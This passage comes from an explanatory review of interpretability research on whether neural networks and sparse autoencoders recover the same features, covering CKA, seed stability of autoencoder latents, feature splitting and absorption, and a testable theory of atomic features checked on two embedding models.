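Even a perfect CKA wouldn't show that two models have the same features. The earlier network that sorts red and blue eggs and cubes might have one feature for red and another for cube, along directions at right angles. It would then place a blue egg at (0, 0), a red egg at (1, 0), a blue cube at (0, 1) and a red cube at (1, 1). A second network might have four features, one for each kind of object, and store them as two opposite pairs. It would place the blue egg at (1, 0), the red cube at (−1, 0), the red egg at (0, 1) and the blue cube at (0, −1). Both networks arrange the objects in a square, with the same objects at neighbouring corners, so CKA and the overlap of each object's two nearest neighbours are both 1, even though the networks have no feature in common.

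Conversely, superposition can make networks with the same features look different. Suppose two networks both have features for cats, dogs, cars and trains, and both store them in two dimensions as opposite pairs. One puts cats opposite cars and dogs opposite trains, while the other puts cats opposite dogs and cars opposite trains. If we compare them on four inputs, one for each feature, CKA and the overlap between each input's two nearest neighbours are both 0.5, below the average of 0.67 that pairing the inputs at random would give. A sparse autoencoder that recovered the four directions in each network would show that the features are the same.

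Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied this effect on the matching of neurons. If a neuron in one model represents a single feature, and its counterpart in the other model mixes that feature equally with two unrelated ones, their correlation is only 1/√3, or 0.58. They trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. Matching autoencoder latents instead of neurons gave much higher scores with 16 and 32 neurons, but a lower score with 8, perhaps because those two networks had fewer features in common.

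The results for image classifiers were less consistent. In a vision transformer, latents matched better than neurons at both layers tested. In ResNet50, they matched better at the deeper layer but worse at the intermediate one. Longon and colleagues also used a linear function to predict one model's activity from the other's. Latents usually predicted the other model's neurons better than neurons did, but they predicted its latents worse, possibly because errors from both autoencoders accumulated. Since nobody knows the true features of these classifiers, the researchers couldn't rule out that the autoencoders had created some of the agreement.

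Bangachev and colleagues propose that shared features explain why models agree more about which inputs are neighbours than about exact distances. In their account, every input has a small set of attributes that is the same for all models, but each model represents them with its own directions and strengths, plus some random error. If the directions overlap little and the errors are small, inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in every model, but their exact distances will differ because the models give the attributes different strengths. Better models would agree more because they have learned from more data and make smaller errors. Consistent with this, the researchers found that text models agree more about common words than rare ones.

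To test the account, they trained TopK autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from models of images, text or both, then compared neighbourhoods on a collection of captioned photographs. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the latents than between the original activations, especially when one model represented images and the other text. This fits the idea that the models share features, but, as the eggs and cubes show, overlap can be high even if the features differ.

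Bangachev and colleagues therefore also paired the latents of different models one to one, choosing the pairing that maximised total similarity over the same photographs and captions. This total was thousands of standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the inputs. This is more direct evidence of shared features, including between image models and text models. But in a large collection, even a weak resemblance can be that far from chance, so the test doesn't show how many latents represent the same thing.

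## Does one model always yield the same list of features?

Researchers who match latents between models train a separate autoencoder on each model, so some of the disagreement they find may come from the autoencoders. They can measure how much by keeping the model fixed and changing only how they extract the latents. This also tests whether a model has a single correct list of features, as we would expect if it were made of features.

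### Two runs on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. Each latent has a direction in the same activation space, so we can compare latents across the two autoencoders by cosine similarity.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to work out which latents correspond. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose latent A1 in one dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with B1 and 0.80 with B2 in the other, while A2 has 0.90 with B1 and 0.30 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.25, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives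 1.70, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing. In practice, it paired most latents with their nearest counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose ran the matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Here too, the best match among random directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2, so 0.7 is a stricter threshold than its angle of about 45 degrees may suggest.

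By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The researchers also trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, bringing the total to nine, and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This proportion fell slowly as they added autoencoders, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

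Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation distinguished texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The other run's dictionary had no close counterpart to it. Its partner there responded to characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.10.

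### Which latents recur?

With only two runs, it is hard to tell a latent that rarely recurs from one that was missed once. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about three quarters of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable (recurring in at least 95 per cent of the other runs), and 10 per cent were unstable (recurring in at most 5 per cent).

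This result is more favourable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model, used dictionaries half the size, and ignored the encoder in their test.

The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and they more often responded to superficial properties of the text. Automatic explanations mentioned a substring for 39 per cent of unstable latents, compared with 11 per cent of stable ones. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Unstable latents therefore seem to contribute less to the model's predictions on average, although a rarely active latent could still matter a great deal for a particular question.

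Stability also depends on the model having learned something. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller proportion of the latents was stable, though automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly.

Statistics from a single run can help predict which latents will recur in others. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, combined six simple statistics for each latent, such as how often and how strongly it was active. The combined score ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, contrary to the researchers' expectation that every run would find the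 isolated directions. Stable latents and their closest matches in other runs were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while correlations with the second-closest matches were near zero.

### What changes the result?

The rule that enforces sparsity has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on the same layer of GPT-2, with the dictionary size fixed:

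| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Autoencoders with the older L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they rebuilt the activations less accurately than TopK autoencoders with a similar number of active latents. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference in stability, because TopK with 80 active latents had three times as many unstable latents as JumpReLU with 93, even though both explained the same share of the variance.

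With TopK, the dictionary is less stable when more latents can be active at once. Lim and colleagues found that about 64 per cent of latents recurred in all three of their runs on Pythia-70M when up to 64 could be active, 56 per cent when 128 could, and only 3 per cent when 256 could. In the last case, 69 per cent of the latents were never active, but even among the rest, only about 16 per cent recurred. The layer has only 512 dimensions, so with 256 directions available for each token, sparsity probably does little to narrow down the possible solutions.

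Longer training makes the runs agree more. In the dictionaries with 64 active latents, Lim and colleagues compared the latents that recurred in every run with those that recurred in none, leaving out those in between. The recurring ones made up 15 per cent of this group after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion. But longer training may not remove the disagreement entirely, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable proportion levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens. All of these studies presented the data to every run in the same order, which probably makes the runs easier to match than if the order had also varied.

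Larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their latents, and some of the highest figures come from small ones. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between GPT-2 dictionaries, but that those dictionaries were smaller than their own and used an L1 penalty. One such study, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), reported that 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. Its test was more lenient, since it considered only the nearest decoder direction.

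In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an extremely small dictionary, with only 15 latents, on a reasoning model. They averaged the activations over each sentence because they wanted broad categories of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3 per cent) matched. This shows that runs can agree on a few broad directions that account for much of the variation between sentences. But a dictionary with far fewer latents than the layer has dimensions isn't meant to list everything the layer represents, so its stability is little evidence that such a list would be unique.

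### Can better training make the list stable?

If the variation is a defect of the training method, a better method might remove it. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the proportion of live latents shared across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, by a strict test like that of Paulo and Belrose. It also left about 90 per cent of the latents inactive, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live in one dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from reducing the dictionary to a suitable size. But the number of shared latents also seems to have risen, from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600, so the penalty did more than remove latents that differed between seeds.

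These percentages depend heavily on the training recipe, not just on the model. In their baseline, which lacked the penalty, fewer than 10 per cent of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a latent from another seed. Lim and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model, Pythia-70M, and found that 64 per cent of latents passed a similar test in their best setting.

In ordinary training, a latent may respond to one direction and add a quite different one to the reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) rules out the worst mismatches by requiring the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal 1. This made dictionaries from different seeds more alike, improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used the ones that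 recurred most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had more stable latents.

Runs can also agree because of how they were set up. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the apparent stability of an earlier method, archetypal autoencoders, to the runs having shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had the same random seed, which probably helped other researchers match latents between its layers. An autoencoder that always started from the same weights and saw the same data would produce the same list every time, even if the list was wrong. A more stable method is therefore better evidence for a unique list if its runs start from different weights and nothing in the training favours one answer in advance.

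### What happens when the dictionary grows?

Researchers must also choose the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered roughly the same text as the single latent, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

The three latents made sensible distinctions. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes readable text. The digit latent also gave much less support than the letter latent to a digit coming next. This is because the tokenizer usually combines two digits in a row into a single token, so a one-digit token is unlikely to precede another digit.

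Bricken and colleagues found that latents could merge as well as split as the dictionary grew, so splitting doesn't always produce a tree in which each broad latent divides into narrower ones. They still saw splitting as benign, and conjectured that smaller dictionaries summarise an idealised set of features. If so, the choice of size matters less than it seems, because every dictionary describes the same features at a different level of detail.

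Feature absorption fits this picture less well. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from 2024 work by David Chanin and colleagues. If a dictionary contains a general latent for words starting with "L" and a specific one for the token "lion", the general latent may fail to respond to "lion".

The sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" along two directions at right angles, **u** and **v**, and the word "lion" produces the activation **u** + **v**. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction needs both latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" latent instead has the direction (**u** + **v**)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, for about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second solution, in which the "starts with L" latent doesn't fire on "lion" despite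 its label. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason seeds disagree. They found no sign of it in their autoencoders, though the available test may not suit the part of the network they studied.

### Is any size the right one?

Leask and colleagues asked whether some dictionary size would produce "canonical units". These would be unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be divided into smaller parts). They developed one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

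The test for completeness, called stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the researchers call it novel, because it supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something already there. For example, if an activation is 2**d** and the smaller dictionary already rebuilds it, a second latent for **d** contributes another 2**d** and the result becomes 4**d**. To avoid this, the researchers removed the counterparts of duplicate latents from the smaller dictionary and put the duplicates in their place. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they treated a latent as novel if its cosine with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This cutoff predicted the effect on the error fairly well.

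The researchers applied the test to GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes, the smallest with 768 latents. The dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The smaller dictionary also rebuilt activations noticeably worse on texts where the "make sure" latent was active. It had therefore left out some information, rather than just summarising it in less detail.

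A unique list could still exist even though small dictionaries are incomplete, because a large enough dictionary might be complete. The second test is a more serious problem for the idea, because it suggests that larger dictionaries have a different fault. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square using "blue" and "square", but one with nine can have a separate latent for every combination and describe the square using only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, for the same reason as in the "lion" example, but its latents are compounds of the network's features.

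To look for compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on activations. It approximates each direction as a sum of a few others, called meta-latents. One with 2,304 meta-latents used about four of them to rebuild each direction in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents. For instance, a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents including those for scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E.

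These decompositions were often meaningful. A language model given the explanations of a latent's meta-latents picked that latent's description from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a smaller dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Leask and colleagues concluded that latents in large dictionaries are often combinations of latents in smaller ones.

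This is good evidence that many directions can be partly described in terms of others, but it doesn't prove that the model builds them that way. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein latent may be unique to it. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that related latents may have similar directions because they call for similar predictions. Einstein could then be a separate feature that lies near "scientist" because the two make some of the same words more likely. The meta-latents aren't necessarily atomic either, since the researchers chose how many there would be, as they do for an ordinary dictionary.

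### Does a varying list mean that no correct list exists?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and they recommend choosing the size that works best for the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. Paulo and Belrose take a similarly pragmatic view and add that autoencoders seem to diverge as they grow.

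A correct list of features could still exist. Autoencoder training can settle in many different solutions, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the disagreement between seeds, so runs could disagree even if the model had exactly one set of features. The training objective may also favour the wrong list. In the example of colours and shapes, the network has six features by construction, yet a large enough autoencoder would do better on the objective by learning nine compounds. The lists might also describe the same subspaces in different ways, or combine the same atomic features differently.

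The results undermine an argument for a unique list of features, because good autoencoders don't keep finding the same one. They also limit what researchers can infer from a single dictionary. If someone finds no latent for lying in one run, another seed or a larger dictionary might still produce one.

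## Could a unique set of basic features lie beneath the varying lists?

Varying lists could all come from one correct list if each dictionary captured or summarised a different part of it. Bricken and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2023, conjecturing that small dictionaries summarise the idealised set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return. They imagined these "true features" in tight clusters. A small dictionary would have too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it would cover a whole cluster with one less specific latent.

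The conjecture would explain some odd latents in the researchers' smaller dictionaries, such as one that fired whenever a word began with the token "P". Using this layer for such a simple feature would have helped the model's predictions little, since it could have got the same effect by learning which tokens tend to follow which. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the predictions, and the single latent had apparently summarised them.

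Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop a related idea mathematically and derive predictions from it. Their theory differs from the 2023 conjecture on what should happen to broad latents as the dictionary grows. A broad latent that only summarises narrower features should break up. In their theory, however, many broad latents correspond to basic features, so they should survive alongside the narrower ones.

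### The atomic theory

The theory starts from one postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every input *x*,

*f*(*x*) = *A* *z*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's activation, a list of *d* numbers. The columns of *A* are *M* directions of length 1, and *z*(*x*) lists how strongly each of the *M* features is present. The strengths are never negative, and at most *K* are above zero for any one input. The postulate requires the two sides to be equal, whereas an autoencoder only has to make them approximately so.

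The directions must also satisfy

‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries. This condition ensures that the activation determines the features. If two different lists of *K* strengths gave the same activation, their difference *v* would have at most 2*K* non-zero entries and *Av* would be zero, which the condition rules out.

Now suppose that a rival dictionary also rebuilds every activation exactly and meets the same kind of condition. It has *m* directions and uses at most *k* of them at once. Peng and colleagues prove that if the features are "rich" enough, the rival must be the original dictionary in a different order whenever one of these holds:

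- *k* < *K*
- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*

The theorem implies that no exact dictionary can use fewer than *K* directions per input, and that a dictionary smaller than the original must use at least 2*K* for some inputs. For almost all choices of directions, a smaller dictionary needs many more than that. For example, with 100,000 features in 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary of 90,000 would need more than 300 directions for some inputs. The theorem doesn't cover dictionaries that are at least as large as the original and use more directions per input.

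Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves and used AI to prove the final statements. They provide proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so the theorem's correctness is less in doubt than whether its assumptions hold for real models. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist, and that a sceptic might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

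### Coloured shapes and the richness condition

The richness condition applies to every possible set of *K* features. Across the inputs on which no other features are active, the lists of the *K* features' strengths must not all fit into a finite number of subspaces with fewer than *K* dimensions. If *K* is 2, we can plot each input's two strengths as a point on a plane, and the points for each pair of features must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin.

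In the earlier network with three colours and three shapes, the activation for a blue square is *s* times the blue direction plus *t* times the square direction. Could nine compound latents, one for each pair of colour and shape, replace the network's six features?

If *s* and *t* are always 1, the nine kinds of object produce only nine points. The nine compound latents rebuild these points exactly, using one direction per object instead of two. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, because every blue square has the strengths (1, 1) and a single point always lies on a line.

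If *s* and *t* vary independently, the blue squares spread over part of a plane. A compound latent can reach only the points along one line, so nine of them can't fit the data exactly, though they may still fit it fairly well. If the two directions are at right angles, the closest the compound latent can get to a blue square with strengths (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5). The squared error is then 0.5, which is 10 per cent of the blue square's squared length of 5. Autoencoders only approximate activations, so they may learn compounds even when the strengths vary independently.

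Even with independent strengths, the coloured shapes don't fully meet the richness condition. It requires every pair of features to occur together, including red and blue, but if each object has one colour and one shape, only nine of the 15 pairs occur. The six directions are still the only solution of their size, provided none of them is a combination of the others, so in this example independent strengths matter more than seeing every combination. The objects fill nine planes, and any solution that uses two directions at a time needs two in each plane. That makes 18 in total, counting a direction once for each plane it lies in. Each of the original six directions lies in three planes (blue, for example, lies in those for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles), while any other direction lies in at most one. Six directions can therefore reach the total of 18 only if they are the original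 six.

Real data can't meet the condition literally. A model that reads texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, and any finite set of points fits on a finite number of lines. If 100 of 100,000 features are active at a time, there are also more than 10³⁴⁰ possible sets of active features, far more than any collection of texts could contain. The condition is an idealisation, and its relevance depends on how closely real features approach it. A feature such as "this text is in Arabic script" may hardly vary in strength, which would make it easy to merge with others.

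Many features also never occur apart. Every word that begins with "ab" begins with "a", so the narrower feature (the child) is never active without the broader one (the parent). Let the parent have strength *p* and direction **u**, and the child strength *c* and direction **v**. Then

*p***u** + *c***v** = (*p* + λ*c*)**u** + *c*(**v** − λ**u**)

for any number λ. When λ is positive, the right-hand side is an equally exact and equally sparse description in which the child has a different direction. Both latents are still active on the same inputs as before. In a hierarchy, then, there may be a unique answer to which features are present but not to which directions represent them.

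When λ is −1, the right-hand side becomes (*p* − *c*)**u** + *c*(**u** + **v**). This is the solution in the earlier "lion" example, where the latent for words starting with "L" does not activate on "lion" because *p* and *c* are equal. Peng and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which would make *p* − *c* negative. If a child in a real model is never stronger than its parent, this solution remains possible.

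### What can a small dictionary recover?

The uniqueness theorem is about perfect dictionaries, but real ones are approximate and probably too small. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let *p*ᵢ be the proportion of inputs on which feature *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these proportions for all features except the *m* most common. Suppose a dictionary has *m* latents, uses the correct number *K* at once, and has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It must then contain a close match for every feature with

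*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. The theorem thus guarantees a latent for any feature that is sufficiently common compared with all the features beyond the *m* most common taken together. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks, and the guarantee extends from the most common features to rarer ones.

The coloured shapes give an idea of the proof. A dictionary with a small error must rebuild common combinations such as blue squares and blue circles accurately, so some of its directions must nearly span the plane for each. Those two planes meet only along the blue direction. The dictionary's corresponding planes must therefore meet close to that direction, and the proof shows that a latent must lie there. Each feature must occur reasonably often without any given other feature, and the strengths must vary continuously, but not every combination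 has to occur.

If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the theorem's guarantee covers at most about √*m* features in a dictionary of *m* latents, which is 64 for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072. In simulations with known features, autoencoders recovered a much larger fraction, so the true limit is probably much higher. But the theorem doesn't predict how many latents should recur in practice.

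### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from the theory.

1. Many latents in a small dictionary should have counterparts in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
3. A sufficiently large dictionary should contain both parent and child features.

They tested these on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can compare texts. For each model, they trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from collections of questions, answers and other texts. The number of latents active at once, *k*, rose from 32 in the smallest autoencoders to 128 in the largest.

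To test the first prediction, they paired the latents of each dictionary one to one with those of every larger dictionary, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a counterpart in all five larger dictionaries. They also retrained three of the Gemini autoencoders with a different seed.

| Latents | Gemini: matched in another seed | Gemini: matched in every larger dictionary | Nemotron: matched in every larger dictionary |
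|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The result for 4,096 latents is the most favourable of the three. At 32,768, fewer than half of the latents persisted, although they needed counterparts in only two larger dictionaries. In larger dictionaries, a smaller proportion of latents recurred in the second seed, as Paulo and Belrose had found. But the *number* of Gemini latents that recurred rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. We would expect this if larger dictionaries recovered more of one underlying list and filled the rest of their space differently.

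Common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a random persistent latent was more common than a random non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. But the embedding models fall well short of the ideal case. In one set of simulations with true atomic features and the correct *k*, 94 to 96 per cent of latents had counterparts with a similar pattern of activity in every larger dictionary. The figures for 4,096 latents in the embedding models were 60 and 66 per cent, even with a more lenient threshold.

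To test the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two dictionaries from the same model shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. By comparison, at most 15 per cent of principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, matched. This is an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate principal components a long way when two of them have similar variance. Only two of the ten pairs of collections had no dataset in common, so shared text could explain much of the agreement. Each comparison also used a single model, so the results show that a dictionary depends only partly on the text it was trained on, but not that different models have the same features.

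The third prediction is the most distinctive, because researchers usually report that parent features disappear as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested it with word prefixes, places and biological species. For each category, such as words starting with "a", they used half of the data to pick the latent that best identified its members, then tested that latent on the other half. On average, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents did best at every level of each hierarchy.

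Sometimes a parent disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. In a Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88 per cent of the test words in each of four groups: those starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still fired on every "ah" word, but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in the other groups, which now had their own latents. At 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" again fired on at least 93 per cent of each group, and all four groups also had separate latents.

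However, *k* had also risen from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew. When the researchers used a *k* of 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the parent no longer disappeared and came back. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few latents to be active at once. If so, the parent came back because more latents could be active, and the dictionary's size may have mattered little.

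This dependence on *k* makes the theory harder to test. The theory requires *k* to equal *K*, a property of the model that should be the same for dictionaries of every size. Nobody knows the value of *K* for a real model. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 at 4,096 latents stopped the splitting but also reduced the proportion of persistent latents, from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent in Gemini and from 69.4 to 63.6 per cent in Nemotron. Some of this fall may be because several of the larger dictionaries still used a *k* of 64. In GPT-2, too, Gerasimov and colleagues found less agreement between seeds when more latents could be active. If a defender can blame splitting on too small a *k* and disagreement on too large a *k*, hardly any result would count against the theory. An independent estimate of *K* would solve this problem. Peng and colleagues mention a proposal to choose the *k* at which the learned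 directions are closest to perpendicular.

### Which latents are the compounds?

Leask and colleagues saw many latents in large dictionaries as compounds of those in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues argue the reverse, that small dictionaries contain "molecules", mixtures of basic features that separate when the dictionary has enough latents and a suitable *k*. One latent in a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. When Peng and colleagues approximated its direction as a sum of directions from the dictionary of 131,072, the largest contributions included separate latents for each of these subjects.

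This shows that the larger dictionary separates meanings that the smaller one mixes, but it doesn't show that the larger dictionary's latents are basic. The researchers used them as stand-ins for atomic features, and an even larger dictionary might divide them again. The approximation also needed 17 latents, some with negative coefficients, so it was less tidy than a mixture of three subjects.

Better evidence comes from the angles between related latents. If latents for "ab" and "ap" both contain part of the direction for "a", they should point in similar directions. Among the Gemini latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity between two latents was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072, so the common part had apparently disappeared in the larger one. This also counts against part of the 2023 conjecture, that the true features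 would lie in tight clusters. But Bricken and colleagues expected clusters because similar features lead a language model to similar predictions, and an embedding model doesn't predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on a language model's residual stream.

They also speculate that different models share one set of atomic features and differ only in the directions that represent them. As a first check, they matched the 131,072-latent dictionaries of Gemini and Nemotron by activation correlation. About 11,000 latents (8 per cent) had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21 per cent) had one of at least 0.5. The matches include very specific subjects, such as trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. These figures are lower bounds because the search considered only a limited number of candidates for each latent, but most latents in both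 dictionaries remained unmatched.

### Is the stable unit a subspace?

A model might have a unique set of parts that aren't single directions. Suppose it represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle around the origin. The circle lies in a plane, and many sets of latents can describe it. A dictionary could have seven latents, one for each day, or four latents pointing up, down, left and right, with at most two active at a time. We could also rotate the four latents together by any angle, and they would still reach every point.

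If only the seven points occur, the seven-latent dictionary is the sparsest exact description, so there may still be a best list. But if the model also uses the points in between, for times such as midnight on Tuesday, no finite dictionary can represent every point exactly with a single latent. If all the points are also equally common, every rotation of the four latents works equally well. Two training runs could then produce different directions even though the model has one definite feature, the position in the week.

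Engels and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features have more than one dimension. Their work led Olah to revise his definition of a linear representation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues apply a similar idea to autoencoders. As Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of latents, so we should expect autoencoders trained with different seeds to divide it differently.

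A circle that really occupies only a plane is incompatible with the atomic postulate. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which the condition on *A* forbids if two or more features can be active at once. Two directions aren't enough, because their strengths can't be negative and so they can't cover the whole circle. Peng and colleagues reply that the circle may only be a two-dimensional view of several atomic features. They gave Gemini the 366 dates of the year and selected 12 latents related to months. Using only the strengths of these latents, not their directions, they recovered the geometric structure seen in the full embeddings.

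This can happen if neighbouring months overlap, so that the January latent weakens as the February latent strengthens. The strengths then trace a closed loop through the year, even if the 12 directions are all at right angles to each other. Circular patterns can therefore fit the theory, but this example doesn't show that the months are separate basic features, especially since the researchers chose the latents by exploring the data.

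### The shared region in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the subspace account in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. Individual unstable latents rarely recur, but the researchers asked whether these latents at least lie in the same part of activation space.

They first trained a simple classifier to recognise the unstable latents in one dictionary by their directions. It worked almost as well on a dictionary from another seed. They then found the subspaces that best captured the unstable directions of one run, and these captured the unstable directions of other runs nearly as well. Different runs therefore seem to learn different directions within a shared region.

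But this region is very large. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable directions occupy 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable directions and only two for the plane that represents weekdays. The atomic theory could also explain this region. Many unstable latents respond to fragments of words, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. There may be thousands of such features in the region, all of them real, and each dictionary may have room for only some of them and include a different selection.

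To show that the subspace account can work, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 shared a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the subspaces that different runs learned for those 20 were more similar than expected by chance.

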